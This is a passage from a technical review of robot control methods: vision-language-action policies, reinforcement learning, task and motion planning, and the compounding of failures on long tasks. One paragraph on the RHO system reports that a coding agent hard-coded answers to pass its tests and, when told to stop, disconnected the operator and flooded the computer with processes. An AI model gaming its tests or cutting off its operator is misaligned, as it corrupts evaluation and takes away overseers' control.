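*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) applied this method in a VLA from Physical Intelligence, the company that later built π0.7. (The paper prints the training target with the opposite sign, *ε* − *A*, but its update rule requires *A* − *ε*.) The model has 3.3 billion parameters. About 3 billion belong to a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web, and 300 million to an "action expert" that does the refining. The model takes two or three camera images, a command and the joint angles, and outputs a chunk of 50 actions, each with up to 18 numbers for two arms, two grippers, a torso and a mobile base.

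On a consumer graphics card, one pass takes 73 milliseconds, with 46 spent processing the images and command and 27 on all ten refinement steps. Most of the robots accept 50 commands a second, which is the often-quoted control rate of 50 Hz. They execute 25 actions from each chunk before the policy uses new images, so it updates about twice a second. Between updates the robot runs in open loop. If someone moves a cup just after an image is taken, the arm can keep heading for the old position for up to half a second.

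Later designs shorten this delay or reduce its effects. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds so that a new chunk continues smoothly from the movement under way. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts the refinement from the actions the robot has just executed instead of from noise.

π0's training data include about 10,000 hours of the company's own demonstrations, covering 68 tasks on seven types of robot, plus public data sets. Engineers then trained it further on selected recordings of single tasks, from 5 hours for the simplest to 100 or more for the hardest. Black and colleagues explain why they used both. Polished recordings contain few mistakes, so a policy trained only on them doesn't learn to recover from one. The larger and messier collection supplies the recoveries, and the polished recordings teach an efficient way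 of doing the job. On long tasks such as folding laundry and packing eggs, π0 averaged more than half of the available points over ten trials each. Its developers concede that not every task works reliably.

The next model, *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), was meant to work in homes it had never seen. Its training data included only about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework, from about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came instead from fixed arms, laboratory robots, and captioned images and questions from the web. After training, π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in new homes, in jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes. Simple controllers move the joints to the positions the network outputs, with no separate trajectory planner or collision detection.

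### Learning from its own attempts

A robot trained only by imitation can't learn which of its own behaviors waste time or cause failures. Amin and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning (learning from the outcomes of attempts) in a method called Recap. The robot tries the task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. Sometimes an operator takes over to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function *V*, then learns to predict a score from the images. The score is minus the number of time steps left until success, with a large penalty for failure.

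The value function allows a program to score each recorded action by its advantage:

advantage = (rewards over the next *N* steps) + *V*(after those steps) − *V*(now)

The robot receives a reward of −1 at every step. Suppose it is predicted to need 100 more steps, and 50 steps later it is predicted to need 30. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = +20, so the robot did better than expected. The program labels actions whose advantage is above a threshold as positive and the rest as negative, and the policy trains on all of them with the label as an extra input. When the robot is deployed, that input is always set to positive.

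Recap more than doubled successes per hour on the two hardest tasks, espresso making and folding varied laundry, and cut failures by at least half. Amin and colleagues also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight, which demonstrates endurance but doesn't measure how often the robot fails.

π0.7 learns from bad attempts in a simpler way. Each recording carries a speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a label for segments that contain a mistake. At run time the prompt requests quality 5 and no mistakes. This let Ai and colleagues use failed attempts and data from their reinforcement-learning experiments without teaching π0.7 to fail. When they left out the labels, performance dropped on every task they compared.

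### Predicting the video as well as the action

A VLA inherits its knowledge from still images with captions, which contain little information about how things move. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, started from a video generator instead. Their 14-billion-parameter model, Nvidia's DreamZero, predicts the next stretch of video together with the robot's movements. In probabilities, the idea is

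*p*(video, actions | past) = *p*(video | past) × *p*(actions | past, video)

One network learns to predict both how the scene will probably look and which movements would produce that change. After the robot executes a chunk of movements, real camera images replace the predicted ones, so mistakes in the video don't build up. Video generation is slow, and producing about seven chunks a second required a 38-fold speed-up.

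DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as leading VLAs on new tasks and in new environments. It also adapted to an unfamiliar robot using 30 minutes of recordings of that robot in unstructured play. Of the learned designs here, world action models come closest to a planner's list of effects, because they predict what the world will look like after the action. A predicted video can still be wrong, and Ye and colleagues found that video quality largely determines movement quality. DreamZero also generates the video and the actions together, whereas a planner considers several possible actions and rejects those that lead to a bad state.

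### Where the plan is

A symbolic robot's plan is a list that an engineer can print. A learned robot may also produce readable steps. For example, π0.5 first generates the next subtask as text, such as "pick up the plate", and then computes movements to fit it. The same network does both, but it updates the subtask less often than the movements.

Black and colleagues tested how much the subtask text matters by varying the source of subtasks for π0.5's movement stage. The complete model did best, ahead of even a human expert choosing each subtask. The second-best automatic version had trained on subtask labels but wrote no subtasks at run time. A version trained without those labels did significantly worse, and using GPT-4 to choose the subtasks did worst. So most of the benefit came from what the model learned in training. The subtasks give a reader a useful summary, but the robot can do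 much of the job without writing any.

A policy may also keep part of the plan in memory. π0.7 can take up to six earlier frames from each camera, one second apart, which helps with tasks where the current image doesn't show what has already happened. π0.5 has less context. Its developers saw it open and close a drawer several times while putting things away, which they attribute to subtask predictions that are sensitive to distractions.

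*AIRoA-0* (Wu, Ota and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Japanese organisation AIRoA that tracks progress more explicitly. The robot has only a camera on each wrist, and the two views often match several steps of a task, so the developers divide each task into stages. For sorting machine parts into eight numbered cells, the stages are cells 1 to 3, cells 4 to 6, and cells 7 and 8. The network predicts the current stage and averages its predictions over time so that one wrong prediction has little effect. It then passes the resulting stage as text to the part of the system that generates movement. A short memory holds the last ten positions of the grippers.

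These stages resemble OntoAgent's scripts, except that they have no preconditions. If the stage predictor mistakenly settled on cells 7 and 8 while cell 2 was empty, no component would catch the error, because averaging only filters out brief errors. π0.5's subtasks also lack preconditions. The network outputs "put the plate in the sink" because similar images preceded similar labels in training. The system does not check that the gripper is holding a plate or predict the result of the action, whereas a planner does both within the limits of its model.

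### What learned policies do well

Learned policies have their clearest advantage with soft objects and continuous contact. A crumpled shirt has no short description in terms of "on", "clear" and "holding", and a policy that works from images doesn't need one. π0.7 can peel vegetables and replace the bag in a trash can without extra training for either job. It folded a T-shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no laundry recordings, and did about as well as expert human operators on their first attempts with the same arms.

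AIRoA-0 learned two-handed tasks from 16,151 hours of recordings of people using handheld grippers, with no robot present. Wu and colleagues compared it with four other VLAs, including π0.5, on ten tasks at a site that doesn't appear in the recordings.

| Task | Hours of demonstrations for this task | AIRoA-0 | Best of the four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour sorting | 4.1 | 97% | 45% |
| Fuel bracket | 6.3 | 93% | 47% |
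| Orange pyramid | 3.4 | 90% | 52% |
| Letter blocks | 3.4 | 84% | 24% |
| Parts kitting | 4.0 | 83% | 30% |
| Cup pyramid | 17.9 | 80% | 71% |
| Towel folding | 3.3 | 73% | 22% |
| Robot vacuum (changing pads and brush) | 5.3 | 73% | 14% |
| Pencil case (opening the zip) | 8.8 | 73% | 36% |
| Earbuds | 25.8 | 30% | 18% |

AIRoA-0 averaged 78%, while the other four averaged between 14% and 27%. Taking the best competitor on each task gives 36%. AIRoA's own staff ran the tests of all five models, but they took some care to be fair. All five trained on the same demonstrations of each task, and the four competitors got their best result from a search over settings, while AIRoA-0 used one recipe throughout. However, AIRoA-0 had already trained on thousands of hours of data from these grippers and wrist cameras, whereas π0.5 had learned with a forward-facing camera as well and had to adapt to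 a new kind of view from a few hours of data. AIRoA-0 also started from π0.5's public weights, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra data from that of the stage predictor and the other additions.

The percentages also include partial credit, so they aren't the share of attempts that fully succeeded. A robot that always placed five of six parts correctly could score 83% without ever finishing the task. Each figure averages 15 trials, which is enough to establish the wide gap for the robot vacuum but not the smaller one for the cup pyramid.

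Learned policies can also correct themselves when something goes wrong. During colour sorting, a person pushed the bins aside while an arm was lowering a green part, leaving the red bin underneath. The arm moved across to the green bin and dropped the part there, although no recording showed a robot handling a disturbance. Policies also often retry after a slip, because the next images show the object still on the table and the policy moves as its demonstrators did when they saw an object there.

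Policies can also handle new objects to a limited extent. Black and colleagues asked π0.5 to pick out a named object from five. They placed the right one farthest away so that a policy that ignored the instruction would be right only about 20% of the time. Some objects, such as a funnel and a pair of safety goggles, belonged to categories absent from the robot data. Accuracy rose with the number of homes in the training data, but more slowly for these unfamiliar categories. Removing the web data made π0.5 significantly worse on the unfamiliar categories, which suggests that it had learned about them from that data.

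### Will more data close the gap?

Wu and colleagues trained the same model on between 6% and 100% of their recordings, then gave each version the same further training. The error in predicting people's movements in held-out recordings followed a power law:

*L* = 0.063 × *D*^(−0.035)

where *D* is the number of hours. Each doubling of the data cut the error by about 2.4%, with no sign of levelling off up to 16,000 hours. Data on homes point the same way. As Black and colleagues went from 3 locations to 104, π0.5's performance in new rooms generally improved, until it matched a version that had trained in the test rooms themselves.

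The supply of demonstrations is improving too. People can record them with handheld grippers without needing a robot, whereas remote control requires one robot per person. AIRoA's collection is larger than the 10,000 hours behind π0, and six of its ten tasks needed only three to six hours of new demonstrations. The optimistic case therefore depends on having one large, varied collection, so that each new task needs little new recording.

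Aude Billard countered in the 2025 debate published in *Science Robotics* that data are scarce. Developers of learned policies accept much of this. Black and colleagues call it infeasible to cover complex household jobs just by collecting more robot data, and Ye and colleagues think no fixed set of recorded tasks can capture all the ways objects and robots interact. They therefore train policies on data from other robots, the web and ordinary video. The results in new homes and on new tasks suggest that this works better than one would expect from the scarcity argument.

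The power law does not strongly support either side. Taken literally, it implies that halving the error would require about 400 million times as much data. Some error will always remain, however, because people vary in how they do a job, and a small drop in error could mean many more finished tasks. Wu and colleagues measured how data affected prediction error, but did not test how often each version succeeded on a robot. The earbuds task had the most demonstrations of the ten and the lowest score, though it may be harder than the others. Nobody can yet calculate how many hours of data it would take to get from 30% to 99%. Black and colleagues likewise wrote of π0 in 2024 that it was unclear how much data, or what kind, near-perfect performance would require.

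For safety-critical work, the type of data matters more than the total amount. Accidents are rare, and people recording demonstrations try to avoid them, so ten times as many hours of competent work may add very few examples of a dropped medicine bottle or a person's hand in the robot's path. Recap helps because the robot collects its own failures, but this requires letting it fail, which is acceptable when it is making espresso and much less acceptable when it is working with a patient.

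## How planners and learned skills are combined

A planner can put fifty steps in a valid order, but it can't carry out a step such as folding a towel. Engineers combine it with a VLA, which can fold the towel but has no explicit record of what must be true before it starts. They do this in several ways, which differ mainly in what the two parts pass to each other and in which part determines that a step is finished.

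### Task and motion planning

Task and motion planning, the oldest combination, needs no learning. It searches jointly for the order of actions and the collision-free movements that carry them out. Robots need it because a plan can be valid in PDDL and still be impossible for the arm to execute.

Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, use the example of a robot that has to put a pot on a stove burner. The symbolic part proposes four actions: move to the pot, pick it up, move to the stove, place it. This is a plan skeleton, which fixes the actions but leaves their numbers open. The open numbers are the grasp *g*, the arm's joint positions at the pot and at the stove (*q*₁ and *q*₂), the pot's final pose *p*, and the two paths. Each action constrains them:

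- Pick: *g* is a stable way to hold the pot, and an arm at *q*₁ reaches the pot with that grasp.
- Place: the pot rests stably at *p*, and an arm at *q*₂ holding it with the same *g* puts it there.
- Move: the path is continuous and hits nothing, counting a held pot as part of the arm.

Because *g* appears in both pick and place, a grasp that gets the pot off a shelf may make it impossible to set down on the stove. A typical algorithm works like this:

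1. Search over the operators for a skeleton that reaches the goal.
2. Choose values for the open numbers, either by sampling a few at a time or by solving for all of them together.
3. Check the constraints, leaving slow collision checks until late.
4. If they all hold, return the plan. Otherwise try other values, and after enough failures go back to step 1 for a different skeleton.

If a kettle is on the burner, no values fit the first skeleton, and the search tries one that moves the kettle first. Some planners reverse the order and sample many grasps and poses before they choose any actions. Others alternate between sampling and choosing actions. Shakey planned its actions first and its movements second, and could not look for another plan if the movements were impossible.

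The guarantee is weaker than a complete classical planner's, because failing to find a workable grasp by sampling doesn't prove that none exists. Like a classical planner, the basic method assumes a fully known world and actions that always have their stated effects. It also needs rigid objects with known shapes, so it can't handle deformable objects such as towels.

### Learned skills under a planner

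A trained policy can perform actions that are hard to describe geometrically. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Athalye and colleagues, 2022) describes how a planner can use such a policy. Each skill has three parts: an operator, a policy, and a sampler that proposes a precise target state. The robot starts the skill only when the operator's preconditions hold. The sampler must propose a target in which the operator's effects are true, and the policy must reach it. The skill stops when the predicted facts hold or when it reaches a step limit.

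The sampler supplies detail that the symbols leave out. In one test environment, a robot has to press buttons, some of them out of reach, and a stick is available. No predicate expresses reach, so the planner first tries the shorter plan of pressing both buttons by hand, which fails when the policies are simulated. A later plan uses the stick. The first sampled grasp leads to a collision and the next one works, although the symbols represent both grasps by the same fact, "holding the stick".

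Silver and colleagues learned the skills from 100 to 250 demonstrations per environment, with the predicates given in advance. Their program finds a skill's preconditions by keeping every fact about the objects involved that was true at the start of every recorded use of the skill. This tends to keep unnecessary conditions, which is safer than leaving out necessary ones. The program can't find a condition that no predicate expresses, or one that concerns an object not involved in the skill.

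In this scheme, the planner decides which skill runs and when it ends, and the policy controls only the movement. Before the robot moves, the planner tests each policy in a simulator that predicts the outcome exactly. A VLA in a real kitchen has no such simulator and no reliable signal that it has finished.

*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) fills the second gap with another learned model. Its planner calls versions of π0.5 trained for particular skills. Each call contains the skill's name, the objects, a text instruction, a step limit (800 for most skills) and a postcondition, such as "the radio is within arm's reach". Every 200 steps, a vision-language model uses three camera views to check whether the postcondition holds. If the output is yes with a confidence above 0.6, the planner moves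 on to the next skill. If the steps run out, the planner retries or changes the plan.

A planner and a learned policy can also split a single movement between them. *SkipVLA* (Agrawal, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical motion planner to move the arm through free space and calls the VLA only for contact, such as grasping and placing. The VLA's vision-language part supplies the target pose for each planned motion. This split is mainly for speed, but it also lets a conventional collision check cover the movements between contacts.

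### A learned policy with a stage pointer

A simpler arrangement keeps one VLA in control throughout and adds an explicit record of the current step. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed grammar to split an instruction into steps such as "pick up the black bowl" and "place the black bowl in the bottom drawer". A stage pointer marks the current step, and the VLA receives the full instruction plus that step.

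The pointer moves forward only if a minimum time has passed, a small trained classifier classifies the step as complete, and the gripper satisfies a symbolic rule. For a pick, the last command must have been "close" and the fingers must still be some distance apart, which suggests that something is between them. For a placement, the gripper must have held something during the step and then opened. Steps that need no grasp have no gripper rule. The pointer can't skip a step or go back.

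These rules and their gaps are easy to inspect. Any object that is wide enough satisfies the gripper rule, including the wrong one. If the bowl slips out after the pointer has moved on to "place", the pointer can't return to "pick", so recovery depends on the VLA.

On ten long tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, NS-VLA succeeded in 42.0% of attempts, compared with 29.3% for the VLA it is built on. Both had only five demonstrations per task. The size of the gap is uncertain because the plain VLA's score had a standard deviation of 25.6 points over three training runs. On a real arm, NS-VLA succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and the plain VLA in 40.

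The pointer itself accounts for little of this. In a separate set of 500 simulated attempts, removing the plan and pointer at run time reduced success only from 40.6% to 38.0%. Removing the practice stage, in which the policy trains on its own successful attempts, reduced it to 28.2%, and removing training on individual steps reduced it to zero. π0.5 likewise gained more from training on subtask labels than from writing subtasks. In the real-robot tests, NS-VLA was 20 points ahead even on tasks that involved picking up only one object. The plan for those tasks has a single step, and the VLA receives exactly the same input as it would without NS-VLA, so the gain must come from training or chance.

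The gripper rule makes the record of progress more accurate. With it, 68.2% of the pointer's moves coincided with the real completion of a step or preceded it by at most three action chunks, compared with 23.2% without it. Nearly a third of the moves still didn't match what had happened. In another example, someone reworded an instruction to end with a request to make sure the drawer was closed, and the grammar produced a plan with no step for closing it. The robot completed the task anyway, presumably because the VLA still had the full sentence. The VLA ultimately determines the robot's actions, since the pointer can prompt it but can't stop it from doing something else.

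In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (2026), Chavan, Shi and colleagues at Fraunhofer IPK and TU Berlin describe a task graph in which each node has an instruction, preconditions, signs of success and failure, and the person or robot responsible. A separate memory records events. For example, the robot uncovers a marked board and a person sprays it. The graph lets the robot wipe the board only after the cameras detect the spray.

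Chavan and colleagues tested only part of their system. They trained π0.5 on 231 recordings of a seven-step job with surgical instruments and ran five of the steps. When software drew a ring around the relevant place in the camera image, the robot succeeded in 25 of 25 trials. Without the ring it succeeded in 20, and in all five failures it put an instrument in the wrong container. But the instruction in both conditions referred only to the "highlighted" destination, so without the ring the robot couldn't know which container was meant. It chose correctly in five of ten such trials, the rate expected from guessing. The result shows that π0.5 can follow a visual cue. They haven't yet tested whether the graph chooses the right step, or whether the whole system completes the job.

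### A language model limited to legal actions

A language-model planner can propose taking an apple out of a closed fridge. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) prevent this by using a PDDL model to restrict what the language model can write.

A language model produces text in tokens (words or parts of words), assigning a probability to each possible next token. At every point, their program lists the actions whose preconditions hold in the current state and allows only tokens that continue the name of one of them. If *C* is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of token *v* is

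*p*′(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / Σ *p*(*w*), with the sum over all *w* in *C*

for any *v* in *C*, and zero for everything else. Suppose the model gives "take" a probability of 0.6, "open" 0.3 and "go" 0.1, but everything the robot could take is in the closed fridge. The program removes "take", and the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. Once the action is complete, the program applies its effects to the state and draws up a new list.

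A legal plan may still lead nowhere, so Albinhassan and colleagues add a tree search. It tries many continuations, estimates how far each one leaves the robot from the goal, and spends more effort on the promising ones. They tested the parts separately in two household simulators, using a model with 27 billion parameters and the same starting facts each time:

| How the model plans | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
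|---|---|---|
| Writes freely | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Legal actions only | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Tree search only | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Legal actions and tree search | 99.0% | 95.5% |

In VirtualHome, where no successful plan had more than eight actions, either addition was enough. In ALFWorld, where plans had as many as 30 actions, the robot needed both. The full method with a 4-billion-parameter model reached 94.5% in VirtualHome and 90.3% in ALFWorld. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, choosing each action directly from the camera image, reached 91.0% and 50.8%. The comparison is uneven because the direct models had to work out the rules for each action, while the smaller model was given them in PDDL. The table also omits an obvious baseline, a classical planner, which could use the facts, the goal and the PDDL model to search for a plan without a language model.

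Every action must be valid under the PDDL model, but that model depends on a first phase in which a vision-language model explores the rooms and records what it finds. The program accepts that an object is in or on something only if several viewpoints or a successful interaction support it. Most of the remaining failures came from this phase, in about 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks. In one typical case, the vision-language model missed a fork that blended into the tabletop. The robot executes the finished plan in open loop, so it cannot detect the missed fork later.

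### Programs written before deployment

A language model can also do all its work before the robot runs. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach because people can test and maintain the resulting program, and each new problem takes little computation to solve. They distinguish three things the model can write: a PDDL file for an existing planner, the problem-specific parts of a search program, or a complete strategy in code.

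Having a language model write a search program's heuristic is safer than having it write the function that lists the states reachable in one step. An error in that function can make the search return a plan that doesn't work, while an error in the heuristic, which guides the search by estimating the distance to the goal, mostly slows the search down. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) uses a language model to write heuristics that run as ordinary C++ inside a planner and leave its soundness and completeness intact.

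A complete strategy has no such protection, so developers rely on tests, usually running the code on problems that the model wasn't given while writing it. Katz and colleagues note that most systems check little more than the syntax of PDDL files.

*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed robot example. A coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) writes a folder of robot code, which calls trained networks for recognising and grasping objects and conventional routines for movement. The agent runs the code in a simulator, reads the errors, and revises it. The search keeps a new version if it earns more reward than the version it was revised from on a small batch of tasks. It also keeps versions that are best at any one task, since a program that is mediocre overall may contain the solution to a hard case. One search took 200 rounds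 and cost $2,821.

The finished code includes precautions that an engineer might have written, such as measuring how far an object has shifted in the gripper, rejecting grasps that the arm can't reach, and checking the scene again after acting. Elmaaroufi and colleagues compared this code with CaP-Agent0, which keeps rewriting its code during the task and makes up to 66 calls to a language model per trial.

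| Simulated task (100 trials each) | RHO | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 98 | 97 |
| Stacking cubes | 98 | 98 |
| Restacking cubes | 54 | 89 |
| Fitting a nut on a peg | 1 | 0 |
| Wiping a spill | 100 | 100 |
| Lifting with two arms | 53 | 74 |
| Handing over between arms | 86 | 20 |
| All tasks | 70.0% | 68.3% |

RHO's small lead comes entirely from the handover task, and it does clearly worse on two others. Its advantage is that it needs no language model while the robot works. CaP-Agent0 fell to 24% when it had to write its code in one attempt, without corrections.

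A second test moved the objects in LIBERO tasks or changed the instructions. RHO succeeded in 45.0% of 3,000 trials and π0.5 in 12.8%. Code that computes a grasp from an object's detected position adapts more easily when the object moves than a policy that has learned a familiar movement. RHO's code is readable, but its 45% success rate is still low. Elmaaroufi and colleagues expect the programs to work on real robots once engineers adapt the perception and retune the numbers fitted in simulation, but they haven't tried it.

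Relying heavily on tests also gives the coding agent an incentive to cheat. In an early run, the agent wrote fixed answers for individual trials. When told to stop, it disconnected the operator and overloaded the computer with new processes. The developers responded by isolating the agent from the scoring program.

### When a skill doesn't do what its operator says

In all these arrangements, the planner still depends on true starting facts and accurate operators, and operators are harder to make accurate when the skills are learned. Rui and colleagues measured what happens when skills have to start from the state the previous one left behind.

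In the first test, each skill started from a clean state taken from a human demonstration. Picking up succeeded in 28 of 29 attempts, opening doors in 7 of 7 and placing in a container in 11 of 13. Overall, 90 of 104 attempts succeeded (87%). When the same trained skills were chained in the same simulated homes, only 100 of 232 attempts succeeded (43%), and one task in ten was completed. Repeated tries from the same bad position lower the success rate for chained skills, and the mix of skills was different, but these two factors are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

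Rui and colleagues traced 130 of the failed attempts to three causes. In 58, the robot reached the object but failed to grasp, press or place it. In 37, it had lost sight of the target or chosen the wrong one. In the other 35, it had stopped too far away for the next skill to work. A skill can cause such problems even when it works as intended, as when the robot opens a door and loses sight of the object it needs next.

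Some of these failures come from an incomplete model. The postcondition for moving originally required only that the robot be in the right area. When the researchers changed it to "within arm's reach", the robot went back, moved closer and turned on the radio, the only task it completed. They now propose deriving such checks from the next skill. For example, before placing an object in a container, the robot must be holding the object and the container must be within reach. PDDL operators have always had preconditions of this kind, but here a vision-language model has to judge from images whether they hold.

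That judgement is a weak point. Two of the researchers reviewed 21 steps that the model had marked as failed and agreed that 20 had failed. They give no comparable figure for steps marked as complete, although passing an unfinished step is the more dangerous error, and their results suggest it was common. In one run of a task that involved bringing in firewood, the model passed 15 of 16 skill attempts. A person who watched videos of three runs credited the robot with an average of about 10% of the task's 13 reference steps. The scoring was strict and gave no credit for alternative plans, which may explain part of the gap. But if the model did pass unfinished steps, the planner would then have chosen actions that were valid for a state the robot had never reached.

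## Why long tasks fail

A robot can carry out nearly every step correctly and still fail most of its long tasks. Part of the reason is that each added step is another chance to fail, however the robot chooses its actions. Learned policies have further problems that come from imitation, and plans can go wrong in other ways as time passes.

### The arithmetic

If a task has *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability

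*P* = *p*ⁿ

Retrying failed steps can make a long task much more likely to succeed. Suppose the robot notices every failed step and can try it once more with the same chance of success. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, so its success rate rises from *p* to 1 − (1 − *p*)². If *p* is 0.95, the new rate is 0.9975.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
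| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 99%, one retry | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 95%, one retry | 97.5% | 88.2% | 77.9% |

Without retries, a robot that has to finish 100-step tasks 95% of the time can afford to fail only about one step in 2,000.

The success rates in the retry rows are optimistic because they assume the robot notices every failure. If it notices only 80% of them, a retry raises the success rate of a 95% step to 98.8% instead of 99.75%, and the 50-step task succeeds 55% of the time instead of 88%. Some failures, such as dropping an egg, also make a retry impossible.

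The same arithmetic applies to a symbolic robot. The block puzzle's shortest plan has fourteen picks and placements, and their order is provably correct, but the gripper can still slip. If the arm completes each step 95% of the time, the robot finishes the puzzle in 49% of attempts, or 97% with one retry per step.

Steps in real tasks aren't independent, and this usually makes long tasks fail more often than independence would predict. *HELM* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, completed 91.2% of simulated tasks with an average of 2.3 subgoals, but only 58.4% of tasks with an average of 5.8. The first figure implies a success rate of about 96% per subgoal. If the longer tasks consisted of equally easy, independent subgoals, OpenVLA should have completed about 79% of them. The gap of about 20 points could come from harder subgoals, since the two sets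 contain different tasks, or from early mistakes that spoil later steps. Rui and colleagues' skills failed far more often when chained than when started from clean states, which suggests that early mistakes matter.

### How imitation drifts

Demonstrations contain few scenes in which something has gone slightly wrong. When a policy trained on them makes a small error, it reaches a scene a little unlike any in the recordings, where it is more likely to make a bigger error.

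Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes *T* decisions and each decision costs between 0 and 1. In the states that the demonstrator visits, the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator with average probability ε. If *J* is the expected total cost, then

*J*(policy) ≤ *J*(demonstrator) + *T*²ε

Over the whole task, the chance of at least one departure from the demonstrator is at most *T*ε. After a departure, the policy may be in a state that no recording covers, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining decision, for a total of at most *T*. The expected extra cost is therefore at most *T*²ε, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. With ε = 0.1%, the bound is 10 for a task of 100 decisions and 40 for one of 200.

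This is a worst case that assumes the policy never recovers. If it always gets back to familiar states within *k* decisions, the extra cost is only about *kT*ε, which grows linearly with the task's length. In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, a method for getting closer to this. The robot acts, a person labels each state it reached with the action they would have taken, and training continues on the enlarged data. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that ordinary imitation can also avoid quadratic growth. If the demonstrator is deterministic and the network can represent the demonstrator's policy, training on log-probabilities makes the extra cost grow only linearly.

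Ross and Bagnell's bound treats an action as either the same as the demonstrator's or different. That works for discrete actions, but a network never reproduces a continuous value such as a joint angle exactly. For continuous actions, Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie proved a more pessimistic result in 2025. They constructed control problems in which small disturbances die out by themselves and the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic. Even so, any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from the demonstrations can make errors that exceed its errors on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The result doesn't cover policies that take history into account, make abrupt changes or sample their actions in certain ways, or cases where the demonstrations are varied enough. They see this as a reason why action chunks and diffusion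 policies work well. Current VLAs mostly use such methods, so the result doesn't show that their errors must grow exponentially, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay on course either.

Small changes in conditions can change the outcome of a run. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 through pairs of simulated household trials that were identical except for one deliberate change. Turning the external camera by up to 6 degrees lowered the success rate by 18.8 percentage points. Slightly blurring the images lowered it by the same amount, but the failures came earlier. Among trials that succeeded without the change but failed with it, 36.4% of the blurred ones failed at the first stage, compared with 19.0% of those with the turned camera. In another camera condition, four of 80 trials went from success to failure and four went from failure to success,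 so the success rate stayed the same.

These figures come from tasks the policy could already do fairly well. Wang and colleagues screened 16 tasks and kept the four that GR00T N1.5 completed in at least 12 of 20 normal trials. It was too unreliable on the other twelve for a disturbance test to be very informative.

### Losing track of the task

A policy can also fail in a scene it has seen hundreds of times, because the same scene calls for different actions at different stages of a task. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition run from Stanford, a simulated mobile robot with two arms has to complete whole household jobs. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes a radio task from the competition in which the camera images look nearly identical when the robot has just lifted the radio and when it is about to put it back. In a popcorn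 task, opening the microwave looks much like pressing its button once the popcorn is inside. A policy that acts only on the current image cannot reliably distinguish these stages.

They addressed this by tracking stages, much as AIRoA-0 does. They divided each task into 5 to 15 stages of equal duration and gave the network whichever stage won a vote among its recent predictions. These predictions were about 99% accurate on the training data. The system won the 2025 competition, but it fully completed only 12.4% of held-out trials across the 50 tasks, according to BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*.

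Zeng and colleagues tried to count how often a lack of memory is to blame. They ran OpenVLA on 200 long simulated tasks, and two people independently labelled the 83 failures, with substantial agreement. The labels divide as follows:

- 41% were memory failures, in which the robot acted as if it had not finished an earlier subgoal, for example by trying again to put away a mug that was already in the cabinet.
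- 33% were verification failures, in which it attempted something impossible or wrong and nothing checked the action first.
- 26% were recovery failures, in which it carried on after a mistake as if nothing had happened.

A failed trial could have several labels, and 18% of them did. The percentages still add up to 100, so they are probably shares of all labels rather than of trials. The scheme also matches the three components of HELM, the system Zeng and colleagues built to fix these failures. It has no category for clumsiness, so a robot that fumbles a grasp and then moves on would presumably count as a recovery failure, although a better grasp would also have prevented the failure.

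Their experiments on memory are more convincing than the labels. OpenVLA completed 58.4% of the long tasks with its default window of 8 past observations, 63.8% with 32 and 65.1% with 64. When it instead received a correct written list of the subgoals it had finished, it completed 72.4%. The list therefore raised completion by 14 percentage points, about twice the 6.7-point gain from extending the window to 64 observations.

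A robot in a kitchen has no such perfect list. HELM approximates one by storing selected images, each with its subgoal and whether it succeeded, and retrieving the three most similar to the current view. The complete system, which also checks actions and recovers from failures, completed 81.5% of tasks, and removing the memory lowered this to 70.3%. HomeBody's memory records places rather than progress. In the medicine demonstration, Huh and colleagues' humanoid used saved images of the room to find the drug, which was out of view.

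The evidence for stage tracking is weaker, even though the strongest BEHAVIOR teams use it. In *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared predicted stages with stages assigned simply by dividing up the time allowed. Prediction raised full success from 25.2% to 26.9% over 100 tasks, a small gain given that repeated evaluations of their unchanged final system differed by up to 1.8 points. Inferring the stage from the skill in use, such as opening a door, did better than direct prediction (56.3% against 52.5%) on 24 tasks chosen because their skills and stages matched well. Neither comparison included a policy with no stage input. Zhu and colleagues also found only a small difference when they removed their stage pointer, described earlier, at run time.

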